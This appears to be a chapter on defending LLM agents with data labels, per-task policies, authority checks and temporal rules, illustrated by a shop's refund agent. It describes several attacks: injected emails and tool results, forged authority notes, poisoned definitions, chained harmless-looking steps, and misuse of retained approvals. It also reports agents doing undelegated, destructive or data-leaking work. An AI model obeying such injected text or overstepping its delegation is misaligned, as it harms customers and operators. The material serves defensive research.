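After the agent reads Ana's email and Ben's record, the permitted-flow rule prevents it from sending Ana anything. Even a one-line apology for the delay inherits the label that restricts it to shop staff. This gradual build-up of restrictions is called label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and tracking the labels serves no purpose.

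*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) measured label creep in simulated agent systems. How much utility a system lost depended strongly on how its parts were connected, with rank correlations of up to 0.96. The system's size and how its tools were allocated also affected how labels spread. Better designs reduced the loss but could not eliminate it. The shop could start each complaint with an empty input, so that one customer's data doesn't restrict messages to the next. It could also label the fields of a record separately, so that an order's status doesn't carry the restrictions on a home address.

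Software can also estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels of the others. *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels on an agent running on Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. A wrongly dropped label could let Ben's address through without a warning.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared its own tracker, NeuroTaint, with FIDES. FIDES flagged 94 of 140 harmless cases in which the data had not spread, and NeuroTaint flagged one. FIDES missed 23 of 40 flows that occurred through the agent's choice of action, a type of flow its guarantee doesn't cover, while NeuroTaint missed three. However, in a separate group of cases with several sources or overlapping topics, NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 harmless cases, compared with nine for FIDES.

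FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), tracks which protected records the agent has encountered and uses a language model to judge whether a proposed output reveals anything from them. This can catch a paraphrase that a search for names and numbers would miss. It might also allow the apology to Ana, but that decision would again depend on a model's judgement.

Another option is to tell the agent about the labels so that it can plan around them. Kolluri and colleagues did this in Prudentia, which builds on FIDES. With OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES.

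Prudentia can also ask a person to accept a whole document as trusted, so one approval can replace ten when an email lists ten tasks. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar option for lifting restrictions on private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. An employee could reasonably approve one apology to Ana without making Ben's record available for every later email.

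### Data that no one foresaw

Suppose Ana's story is true, and her partner Ben ordered the coffee machine through his account. An agent that can read only Ana's record won't find the order. If the data is labeled instead, the agent can find the order, but the guard blocks it from telling Ana what Ben's record contains.

When a task unexpectedly requires more data, AirGapAgent asks the user. Bagdasarian and colleagues give the example of a doctor who needs information about a patient's lifestyle that the original task didn't mention. In the shop, the request would go to the employee, who would have to decide whether Ana and Ben really share an order. If Ana is lying, her lie could also deceive the employee.

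GAAP collects permissions as the agent works, so it doesn't need a complete set in advance. In a test with 100 tasks, it asked 1.5 questions per task when it saved the answers and 3.8 when it didn't. One early task produced seven questions even with saved answers, and 57 without them.

### When a permitted recipient is the wrong one

A list of permitted readers doesn't record why each reader may have the data. For example, the courier is allowed to receive Ana's home address to deliver her parcels. If a false email leads the agent to send the courier her address for an order she has cancelled, sending it still satisfies the permitted-flow rule. It may also satisfy the data isolation property, which requires only that a flow be permitted.

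The guard must also match each reader to an email address or a service. If somebody has taken over Ana's email account, the guard will treat that person as Ana. If the shop adds a false address for the courier's claims desk to its contact list, the guard will let the agent send customers' details there. If the claims desk changes its address and the shop doesn't update the list, the guard will block messages to the new address.

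A harvesting tool can also be a permitted recipient. Suppose the shop installs a malicious address checker, which needs to receive addresses to do the job it advertises. GAAP would ask an employee whether the checker may receive Ana's address, and the employee, wanting Ana's parcel to arrive, would probably agree. Unless the employee limited the approval to a single use, the saved answer would let the checker receive Ana's address again in later tasks, including those that involve no delivery.

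## Writing a policy for each task

A task policy is a set of rules, written for one task, that states which tool calls the agent may make and with which arguments. The guard can use it to check whether a message belongs to the current task, which it can't do with only a list of approved recipients. For Ana's complaint, the policy might allow a refund on one order and emails to one address. The employee's instruction, "settle Ana's complaint", contains none of those details, so somebody has to supply them before the guard can enforce the policy.

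### What vague delegation costs

Agents otherwise decide for themselves what the user has delegated. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests without an attacker, models carried out roughly a third of requests for work the user hadn't delegated. They carried out fewer once they had seen some legitimate requests. Some of the 300 requests were only slightly out of scope, but 129 involved destroying something, impersonating someone or leaking data.

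With this history of legitimate requests, the models carried out 93.0% to 94.0% of legitimate requests, compared with 91.6% to 95.0% without it, so the history didn't simply make them reluctant to act. But the first complaint of the day may arrive with no history, and an attacker who takes part in the early exchanges could mislead the agent about what the job includes.

An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another, as happened in the email threads that combined an authorised internal job with an unauthorised message to an outsider. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, the agents sent few or none of these messages and still did the internal job.

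The shop should add the sentence because it takes little effort, but this defence still relies on the model to obey. Qin and colleagues measured how much that reliance matters with GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, a set of 150 tasks in fields such as finance and telecoms. They first put their security policy in the prompt, then enforced it with a guard.

| | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
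|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt | 17% | 86% |
| Policy enforced by a guard | 4% | 75% |

The guard provided most of the security, and the whole loss of utility came with it.

### Writing the policy before reading the email

No one has time to write a fresh policy by hand for every complaint, so several systems have a language model write it. If that model reads Ana's email first, though, she can mislead it as easily as she misleads the agent. Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, built at Google, avoids this by controlling what the policy model reads:

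1. The developer decides which information to trust, normally because an attacker is unlikely to have written it. In the prototype this included user names, email addresses, file names and the date, but not the contents of emails or files.
2. When the user sets a task, the policy model receives the task, the trusted information and the tools' documentation.
3. For each tool, the policy model writes whether the agent may use it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and a reason in plain language.
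4. The agent then reads emails and files as usual and proposes tool calls. Ordinary code compares each call with the policy. If it refuses one, it returns the reason so that the agent can try something else.

The policy model finishes writing the policy before the agent opens the first email, and no model helps enforce it. Ana might still persuade the agent to propose a call, but she can't change the rule used to check that call.

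In one published example, a user named Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. The resulting policy forbids deleting email. It allows sending an email if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address is at work.com, and the subject contains "urgent".

This rule allows more than it appears to. The agent writes the subject line, so it can meet the last condition by typing the word, whether or not it is answering an urgent email. The stated reason also limits recipients to users on the work email list, but the condition accepts any address at the company. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the reasons match the rules. Developers can also ask the user to approve a policy before the task starts.

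In their small test, an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro attempted 20 tasks, such as backing up important files by email, on a simulated computer with ten users. The table gives averages over five trials.

| Policy | Tasks completed (of 20) | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | no |
| Allow everything except deletion | 12.2 | no |
| Forbid every change | 0.0 | yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | yes |

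Conseca reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by two on average. Its policies blocked steps that the task didn't strictly require, such as creating an empty file before filling it, and the simple agent couldn't find another way.

The security test used one planted email, in which an employee told the reader to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. The unprotected agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. This is an early result from an old model, and one planted message can't show how Conseca would perform against an attacker who tried to work within its policies.

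### A policy for Ana's complaint

Suppose the employee gives a more exact instruction: settle Ana's complaint about order 5512, refund no more than she paid and only after the warehouse has scanned the machine in, and write to nobody else. A task policy for this might be:

| Tool | Allow the call if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | the order is 5512 | block |
| Read a customer record | the record belongs to the buyer of order 5512 | block |
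| Issue a refund | the order is 5512, the amount is at most €180, and the warehouse system shows a return scan | ask an employee |
| Send an email | the only recipient is the address on order 5512 | ask an employee |

The guard blocks any call to a tool that the table doesn't list. Three calls now reach it.

The agent first proposes a refund of €180 on order 5512 in the honest version of the case. The order and amount match, and the warehouse system shows that the machine arrived on Tuesday, so the guard lets the call run.

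In the dishonest version, Ana still has the machine, but the agent relies on her email and proposes the same refund. The guard finds no scan and refers the call to an employee. Rules that check only the call's arguments would have allowed it, because the two calls are identical. The policy works because the guard gets one fact directly from the warehouse system rather than from the text the agent has read.

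The third call would send Ana's home address to a false email address that an outsider gave the agent for the courier's claims desk. The recipient isn't Ana, so the guard refers this call too. It would do the same if the email address were genuine and the courier needed her details to trace a lost parcel.

A policy model might leave out the condition about the scan. If it received only "settle Ana's complaint" and a description of the refund tool, it could reasonably limit the refund to order 5512 and €180, and Ana would get her money without a check for the scan. The shop therefore has to supply its return rules as trusted information. The policy above also lets the agent pay the same refund twice, so it needs limits on the sequence and repetition of tool calls. It also can't settle a claim that no record can confirm.

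### Policies prepared in advance

A model that writes a new policy for every task may write a different one each time, so approving one good policy gives little assurance about the next. Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, had a model repeatedly generate policies for the same functions in AgentDojo's applications. Even at the setting that minimises randomness, the policies had an average similarity of only about 0.76. They were more similar in structure (0.91) than in meaning (0.60).

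The CSAgent system moves policy writing to the development stage. A developer can use a stronger, slower model, correct its drafts, and give every user the same policies. But the developer doesn't yet know what the user will ask for. Deleting a file may be right when the user names it, but wrong when the user only wants to clear out temporary files.

CSAgent therefore files each policy under a function and an intent. For deleting a file, the examples include:

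- If the user wants to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a designated folder and old enough.
- If the user wants to remove a particular file, the request must name it, and it must not be critical to the system.
- If the user wants to organise a large batch, the files must be confirmed duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup must exist.

When the user sets a task, a second model selects the matching intents from the instruction. Before each function runs, ordinary software checks the conditions against current values, such as a file's age or the arguments in the call. Functions that are always harmless need no policy, and the most dangerous ones always require the user's confirmation.

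This arrangement suits the shop because its agent does only a few kinds of work. The shop could write three refund policies: one requiring a warehouse scan for returned goods, one requiring the courier's confirmation for lost parcels, and one for small goodwill payments. Ana couldn't move her case from the first policy to the third by describing it differently, because the intent comes from the employee's instruction. But "settle Ana's complaint" doesn't identify an intent, so the employee would have to give a more specific instruction.

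On AgentDojo, CSAgent reduced the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.0%, compared with 4.8% for a system that generated and checked policies before every action. In two other collections, Gong and colleagues paired users' requests with actions that didn't match them, and CSAgent allowed 0.1% of these actions in one and 1.2% in the other. It blocked them all after a round of corrections, but this is weak evidence that it would block new ones, because the developers had already seen these failures.

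Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that no unsafe operation runs. For operations that depend on context, the proof defines "safe" as satisfying every rule in the policy, and it assumes that each policy captures all the necessary conditions. If the shop leaves the warehouse scan out of its policy, paying Ana counts as safe. The proof establishes that the guard applies the rules, but the quality of the rules still depends on whoever wrote them.

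### Policies that change during a task

Agents often discover what they need only after starting. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent works, but treats loosening it differently from tightening it.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool under conditions on its arguments. Rules that forbid a call take effect first, and the guard blocks any call that matches no rule. A model writes the first policy from the user's task and the list of tools. After a tool call, the model decides without seeing the result whether the policy might need to change. If so, the model reads the result and proposes a new version.

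Let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. Software applies a proposed policy P′ automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means that P′ allows nothing that P forbids. Since the sets can be very large, a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) checks whether some call could pass P′ and fail P. If the shop lowers the refund limit from €180 to €150, no such call exists, so the change is a narrowing. If it raises the limit to €200, a refund of €190 passes only the new policy, so the change is an expansion and needs approval.

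Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's weekly to-do email contains. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes adding permissions to read email and post to Slack, and someone must approve them. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name, and this restriction takes effect immediately.

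One of the recent messages contains an injected command to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the policy model follows it and proposes permission to send email, the solver detects that this would expand the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse. Without a new approval, those permissions can only shrink, whatever an attacker writes.

With GPT-4o writing the policies and running the agent, Progent lowered the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% without protection to 1.0%. On ASB, another collection of simulated attacks, it lowered the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Without updates to the first policy, the rate on AgentDojo was 2.5%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so an approver wouldn't face many questions.

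Shi and colleagues had the system approve every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so their main figures, including the 1.0%, reflect the policy model's own ability to ignore injected commands and don't measure the protection that approval provides. The rate fell to zero with a human reviewer, but they assumed the reviewer would reject a malicious address. An employee who sees a plausible new address for the courier's claims desk may not know that it is malicious.

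*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that hostile tool results might loosen a policy during an update. The solver flags such a change to a person, but that person still has to reject it.

Progent also supports permanent rules that apply to every task. The shop could forbid refunds above the price paid, and no task policy could override this. Permanent permissions need more caution, because the guard checks the permanent rules first and skips the task policy if one of them applies. If the shop permanently allows the agent to read customer records, a task policy that limits it to Ana's record has no effect, and the agent can open Ben's.

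Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task itself requires, such as a seller tricking an agent into favouring one valid product over another. They removed two such AgentDojo attacks from their tests. Ana's false claim falls under the same exclusion. Progent's conditions check a call's arguments but not the state of the warehouse, so a policy that allows her honest refund also allows the fraudulent one.

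### Checking who granted the authority

Some attacks supply a false source of permission, such as the forged note from the shop's manager. AIRGuard, the guard that Qin and colleagues built around their idea of authority confusion, makes the source of permission part of the check. Before a refund to Ana runs, it would establish:

- the capability, meaning the kind of operation, here a payment. AIRGuard uses a fixed list of kinds, so two tools that do the same thing fall under the same rule.
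- the target, here order 5512.
- the effect, here that €180 leaves the shop's account. AIRGuard considers this instead of the agent's explanation of what it is trying to do.
- the issuer, meaning whoever granted the authority for the payment. A web page or a tool result can't be an issuer.

A single step's authority may be narrower than the whole task's, but never wider. If the step's authority doesn't cover a call, AIRGuard can ask the user, inspect the material involved, run the operation in isolation or block it. AIRGuard also estimates the risk of sensitive calls. A high estimate can make the decision stricter, but a low one can't authorise a call that nobody with authority has approved.

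The manager's note would fail the issuer check because it reached the agent inside Ana's email. Her simpler lie about the warehouse could pass all four checks, since the employee did authorise a refund on that order. Only a narrower grant that requires a scan before the refund would stop it.

AIRGuard also records which document or tool result led most directly to each call. Nobody can yet trace this reliably inside a model, so that part of the record is an estimate.

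Qin and colleagues tested AIRGuard on AgentTrap, a collection of 91 attacks and 50 legitimate tasks in which agents use add-on instructions and scripts from outsiders. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, AIRGuard reduced the attack success rate from 36.3% to 5.5% and the share of legitimate tasks completed from 88% to 84%. ARGUS, an earlier guard that checks whether trustworthy evidence supports a decision, also reached 5.5% with this model, without reducing the share of legitimate tasks completed. With two GPT models, attacks succeeded less often under AIRGuard (8.8% and 9.9%) than under ARGUS (22.0% and 25.3%).

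Seventeen attacks still succeeded with the GPT models, most often because AIRGuard didn't recognise the decisive step as risky. Those steps looked compatible with the task. Intercepting more calls wouldn't necessarily have helped in these cases, because AIRGuard had already examined the decisive call and let it through.

### Legitimate work that policies block

On DTAP-150, an unprotected agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 94% of legitimate tasks. With AIRGuard it completed 76%, still well above the 52% with ARGUS and 42% with MELON, another guard. AIRGuard also reduced the attack success rate from 18% to 6%. Operators who rarely face attacks would notice the 18-point drop in completed tasks sooner than the 12-point drop in successful attacks.

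Over-blocking can also make a guard look better at detecting attacks than it is. In one AgentTrap case, the attacker wanted the agent to publish a misleading ranking of suppliers. AIRGuard blocked the agent from opening the first file, a list of vendors, but allowed seven other reads. The agent never produced the ranking, but AIRGuard had stopped the attack by blocking an ordinary read, not by recognising that the documents were misleading.

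Older tests may understate this drawback. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it has started, so a policy that holds the agent to its original plan scores well. The AgentDyn tasks average 7.1 steps, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and 33 available tools, about two-thirds more. Every task requires the agent to replan along the way and contains at least one useful instruction from an outside source, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first.

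Progent completed far fewer tasks under these conditions. Li and colleagues say this is because accurate permissions are harder to assign over a larger set of tools. The shop's agent has only four kinds of operation, so its policies should be easier to get right than those of a general assistant with access to a person's bank, calendar and files.

Policy writers can look for rules that are too strict or too permissive before customers run into them. *ActGov* (2026) uses a model only to draft the rules. It then uses records of ordinary tasks to find rules that are too strict, and successful attacks to find missing ones. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes generating policies for ten tasks, correcting them by hand and using a few as examples for the rest. One example, for a request to summarise a patient's recent visit, forbids mentioning other patients in the answer. According to the paper,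 this process is still likely to produce some policies that are too strict, too permissive or irrelevant, and to miss others.

The shop could test its draft policy on last month's complaints and count the legitimate refunds that the guard would have refused. If most of them involve machines that had arrived but hadn't been scanned, faster scanning would help more than a looser policy.

### Tasks whose steps come from an email

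Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example of a user who asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email. Conseca's policy model can't read the email, so it can't tell which actions the task needs. It must either forbid actions that the manager properly requested or allow a wide range of actions in advance. In the forwarding test, the policy allowed a wide range when the user asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails.

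CSAgent has a similar problem. Gong and colleagues treated files and calendars as trusted but the web and email as untrusted, and many AgentDojo tasks depend on the web or email. Under attack, the agent completed 53.8% of tasks without CSAgent and 35.5% with it. For tasks involving Slack, the share fell from 64.8% to 18.1%. Some of this loss comes from the test, which ended a task as soon as a check failed. A real system could ask the user and continue.

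Progent handles such tasks better if someone reviews each expansion of the agent's permissions, because the agent can read the email first and request permissions afterwards. The reviewer sees a specific request, such as permission to post on Slack, and can compare it with what the user wanted. However, each review is an interruption, and the reviewer may have no better information than the agent.

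For routine work, the employee can list the possible outcomes in advance. Ana's email might properly lead to a refund, a replacement machine or a repair, and the policy can set conditions for each. Her email can then influence which of these the agent chooses, but it can't add a new one. She can still lie to get a replacement instead of a refund, so each outcome needs its own check against the shop's records.

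### When a model interprets the rules

A rule such as "refund at most €180" needs no interpretation, but other rules contain terms that need a definition, and an attacker may be able to supply it. *Poisoned into Action* (Wu, Chang and Yan, 2026) tested this with Jev, a model that must choose one action from a fixed list.

The 20 tasks belonged to two invented workflows. In one, the model had to choose whether to release a document, release an edited version or refuse. In the other, it had to choose whether to close a security incident, send it for investigation or escalate it as urgent. Each case contained an opaque code, and the rules depended on the code's meaning, which the model could learn only from reference documents. The attacker added text that gave the code a false meaning, but never changed the rules, the list of actions or the trusted facts.

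Each task ran three times under each condition, for a total of 60 trials. Wu and colleagues distinguished security violations, such as leaving an urgent incident in the ordinary queue, from actions that were only wrong, such as escalating a minor incident.

| Where the false meaning appeared | Wrong actions | Security violations |
|---|---|---|
| A document that the search retrieved | 5 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
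| The same document with a companion text | 1 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| A note attached to the case | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| The developer's instructions | 60 of 60 | 30 of 60 |

All five violations in the first row left urgent incidents waiting for routine investigation. The model made no mistakes in the corresponding trials without an attack. The last row shows how completely the model relied on its instructions for the meaning of a term. It isn't an estimate of what a poisoned document can do, because it represents a much more powerful attacker, who can edit the developer's text. Every action was a valid choice from the list, so a check on the output's format would have passed all 60.

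Correct reference material helped but didn't remove the problem. In a separate test, the researchers placed text directly in the model's input and controlled its position. With a false definition and no correct one, the model chose wrongly in 119 of 120 trials. Adding the correct definition reduced the errors to 55. When harmless text replaced the false definition, adding the correct one reduced errors from 60 to zero. Much of the benefit therefore came from giving the model information it needed anyway, and the false definition still misled it in nearly half the trials despite the correct one.

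Wu and colleagues also tried a gate that repeats the decision without each untrusted source and acts only if the answer stays the same. Against the document with its companion text, it stopped the one wrong action but also held back 10 of the 59 correct ones. With no attack, it held back 16 of 60 correct actions, twelve of them because the gate had found no untrusted source to remove and treated this as a failed check. Correcting that error restored all twelve. The evidence for the gate's benefit is a single prevented mistake, and none of the study's three main comparisons reached statistical significance, so the results show a weakness but don't establish how common it is.

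The shop can avoid much of this weakness by keeping definitions with the policy. Suppose its refund rule requires "status R7" and the agent has to search the shop's help pages to learn what R7 means. Anyone who can edit a help page, or get a false one into the search results, can influence refunds without changing the rule. If R7 is a value that only the warehouse scanner can set, and the guard reads it directly, the agent's understanding of R7 doesn't affect the decision. The guard can't check whether a delay was "unreasonable" this way, so a rule that uses that term needs either a model to interpret it or a guard that sends the case to an employee.

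## Limiting the order and duration of permitted actions

Suppose the warehouse has scanned in Ana's coffee machine and the agent has refunded her €180. The next morning she writes that the money never arrived. The agent proposes the same refund, and the task policy allows it because the policy has no condition about earlier calls.

Temporal constraints can prevent this. Some govern the order of actions, such as which must come first and which may not happen twice. Others limit how long a permission lasts after someone grants it.

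### Harmless steps in a harmful order

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that manages files. A user asks it to compress an important document into an archive to save space, then to delete the original, since the archive contains everything. The user then asks it to clear out old archives, and the agent destroys the only remaining copy. Each request is routine, so a check that looked at one call at a time would be unlikely to block any of them.

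The team used language models to generate 483 cases of this kind, each with a chain of two to six tool calls, in simulated settings such as banking, travel and office work. They tested eight models, giving the attacker up to three messages to get the final, harmful call. On average, the attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time after one message and 91.2% after three. The rate for GPT-4.1 was 93.4%. Only Magistral-Small stayed below 90%, at 77.8%. It seldom refused, so Li and colleagues attribute its lower rate to limited ability.

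These rates measure only whether a model takes the last step, because the software had already carried out the earlier steps and written the conversation that led to them. The chain also explains only part of the success, because on 390 of the cases, a single message seeking the same final result worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack.

The team tried four defences on GPT-4.1, all of them in the prompt. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

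| Defence | After one message | After three messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 93.4% |
| Spotlighting, which marks the user's text | 85.3% | 92.5% |
| A list of ten common failures to avoid | 85.1% | 93.2% |
| Summarising the user's intent so far | 79.3% | 87.0% |
| Weighing harms and benefits before each call | 58.6% | 86.7% |

Weighing harms and benefits helped considerably at first, but most of the improvement disappeared when the attacker kept trying. The model refused 29.8% of first messages but only 5.8% of third messages.

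The study didn't test software that checks the sequence of calls. For the archive, the guard could run a simple check that another copy of a file exists before the agent deletes it, without having to decide whether the user means harm.

### Rules about earlier calls

Developers can write rules of this kind in a small formal language. *AgentSpec* (2025) describes one in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and an enforcement step. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment (the trigger) and the amount exceeds a limit (the condition), the software asks the user to confirm the payment (the enforcement step).

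*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules connecting several tool calls. Agent-C keeps a trace, a list of the tool calls the agent has made in the current session. Each entry contains the tool's name, arguments and output, along with any relevant facts from the tools' databases just before the call.

One test setting is an online retailer whose policy requires the agent to identify a customer before doing anything else. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera and gave an order number. The agent opened the order and disclosed its details without first identifying the customer. DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's behaviour against a written policy, was supervising the agent and didn't prevent this.

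In Agent-C, the developer writes a "before" rule. Before the agent opens an order, it must have looked up the customer by email. The lookup must have found a user, the order must exist, and the user must be its owner. Leaving out the check that the order exists, the rule says that for every order o and time t:

open(o) at t ⇒ there is a t′ < t with lookup at t′, and result(t′) = owner(o) at t

Checking that the customer owns the order matters as much as the sequence of the calls. Without that check, a customer could identify herself honestly and then open somebody else's order. In the shop, a rule like this would stop the agent from opening Ben's order at Ana's request.

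Some rules depend on facts that never appear in the trace. The retailer allows refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the agent might not have looked up how the customer paid. Agent-C therefore lets a rule query the tools' databases through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. For a refund, one of these functions compares the proposed payment method with the one on the order.

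In another test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue the refund, although its instructions included the retailer's rule against this. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

### From a rule to a refused call

Agent-C applies the rules while the model is still producing its next action:

1. The model generates a tool call.
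2. Agent-C fetches the facts that the rules need for this call.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and translates both the trace and the rules into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "every" and "some".
4. Z3, a widely used solver, determines whether the trace and the rules can both be true.
5. If they can, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards it and the model tries again.

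The fourth step allows for calls the agent hasn't made yet. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file after opening it. Just after the agent opens a file, the trace contains no call to close it, but the agent can still make one, so Z3 finds no contradiction. Z3 does find a contradiction if the agent opens an order before identifying the customer, because no later call can change which came first.

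With open models, Agent-C controls text generation directly, so it can go back to the start of the rejected call and make the model less likely to repeat it. Companies that host closed models don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to resend the whole input and ask for a new answer. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the model's input, and the agent continues from there.

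With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, going back within the text used up to 40% fewer input tokens and 54% fewer output tokens than starting again, and the agent completed a few more tasks. The two methods enforced the rules equally well.

Kamath and colleagues prove that any call Agent-C allows keeps the trace consistent with the rules. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later call. For example, if a rule requires the model to close a file it has opened and the model stops without doing so, Agent-C ends the session in an error state but can't make the model produce the missing call.

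### What the tests measured

The tests used 165 ordinary tasks from τ-bench and 34 adversarial ones, in which a customer wanted something the policy forbade. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent obeyed the policy throughout. Agent-C raised it from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

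Without Agent-C, Sonnet obeyed the policy in 93.0% of ordinary retail tasks but in only 4 of the 17 adversarial ones (23.5%). It carried out the full harmful action in five of those 17. With Agent-C, neither model did so in any of the cases.

A guard can raise utility here because a task counts as complete only if the agent also obeyed the policy. When Agent-C rejects a call and the model then finishes the task in a permitted way, the task counts as a success instead of a failure.

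The table compares Agent-C with the other guards on ordinary tasks, using Qwen3-32B, a larger open model.

| | Retail conformance | Retail utility | Airline conformance | Airline utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks but let the agent break the policy in about a fifth of them. Kamath and colleagues translated the policies into AgentSpec's language, so its results partly reflect how well they translated them. Agent-C averaged 480 seconds per ordinary task, compared with 409 for AgentSpec and 333 with no guard.

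As with CSAgent's proof, the guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote. In the retail tests, a customer can establish an identity by giving an email address, so an impostor who knows the right address satisfies the "before" rule. The published refund condition accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", so another rule or the refund tool itself has to confirm that the card belongs to the customer. An agent could therefore send a refund to an impostor while scoring 100% on conformance.

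A rule can also depend on something the model reports. Some of the policies require the customer to confirm an action first, and the team gave the agent a tool that records this confirmation in the trace. If an attacker persuades the model that the customer has agreed, the model can record a confirmation that never happened, and Z3 will treat it as true. The shop should have its own software record approvals when an employee clicks a button.

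Writing the rules may be less of an obstacle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C's language, and its version produced the same conformance and utility as the handwritten one when the agent ran on Qwen3-8B, though Claude tended to add unnecessary checks.

### An order rule for refunds

The shop could adopt this order rule:

**Before the agent refunds an order, it must have looked up that order in the current task, the warehouse system must show a return scan, and the payment log must show no earlier refund on the order.**

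The last condition blocks the second payment to Ana. It has to use the payment log because Agent-C's trace starts empty in each session. If Ana writes the next morning and an employee opens a new task, the trace won't include the first refund, so a rule that only counted calls in the trace would let the agent pay her again.

The rule fails if Ana sends back an empty box. The warehouse scans the label, the system records a return and the agent pays her €180. Every step happens in the required order, but the scan shows only that a parcel arrived. The shop could require an inspection instead, but that would slow refunds for everyone.

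### Approvals that outlast their reason

An employee who approves an action usually has one task in mind, but the software may store an approval that applies much more widely. Coding agents are the best evidence of this, because they ask for approval often and many let users save the answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined how eight coding agents store approvals. They traced each approval through the agent's code, then checked their reading by varying one feature of an action at a time and seeing whether the agent asked again. Four of the agents turn an approval into a stored rule that allows later actions:

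| Agent | What the stored rule covers |
|---|---|
| Goose | any use of the same tool |
| Gemini CLI | any command that starts with the same program name |
| Codex | any command that starts with the same words |
| OpenCode | the exact command, within the same project |

In Gemini CLI, a user who permanently approves changing one file's permissions also approves later commands that run the same program on other files. Codex stores the approved opening words of a command but not the task, the project or the user's reason, and the approval still applies in other projects. Cline, Continue, OpenHands and Aider handle approvals through general settings, rules that last for one conversation, or stored refusals.

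The team measured what share of the actions that normally need approval could run without it after a series of ordinary tasks. With Goose, all of these actions could run without approval after one task. With Gemini CLI, the share was 12% after one task and 84% after 64. With Codex and OpenCode, it was only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks.

Retained approvals raised the attack success rate by as much as 35.1 percentage points in simulations and by an average of 24.9 points in tests on three of the real products.

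In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reviewed 17 security advisories for related flaws that vendors had fixed in three agent products. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts behind it changed, for example when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter. The advisories show that the problem occurs in real software, but not how often attackers have exploited it.

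### One authorisation, several callers

An approval given to one program can also carry over to another. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a separate program, the MCP server, holds the passwords and carries out the agent's requests. The payment company or database behind the server can identify only the server, not the sender of the original request.

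Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, call the resulting weakness caller identity confusion. They found that MCP servers handle authorisation in three ways. Some don't check it at all. Many check it once, save the result and accept every later request, whoever sends it. A smaller number tie authorisation to a particular caller and check again when a new caller appears.

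The team analysed 6,137 servers and found that in 2,846 of them (46.4%), authorisation was missing, or was saved or reused insecurely. The share was 52% among servers meant for software developers, and popular projects had the problem too. A further review of 87 widely used projects found eight with flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server. The danger in each case depends on who can reach the server. If only one program on one computer can contact it, there is no other caller to confuse with that program.

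Suppose the shop's refund tool runs on such a server, and the bookkeeper authorises it in the morning to correct a billing error. In the afternoon, the program that sends the shop's newsletter requests a refund from the same server, perhaps because an attacker has misled the program's model. The server is already authorised, so it acts as a confused deputy and pays the refund.

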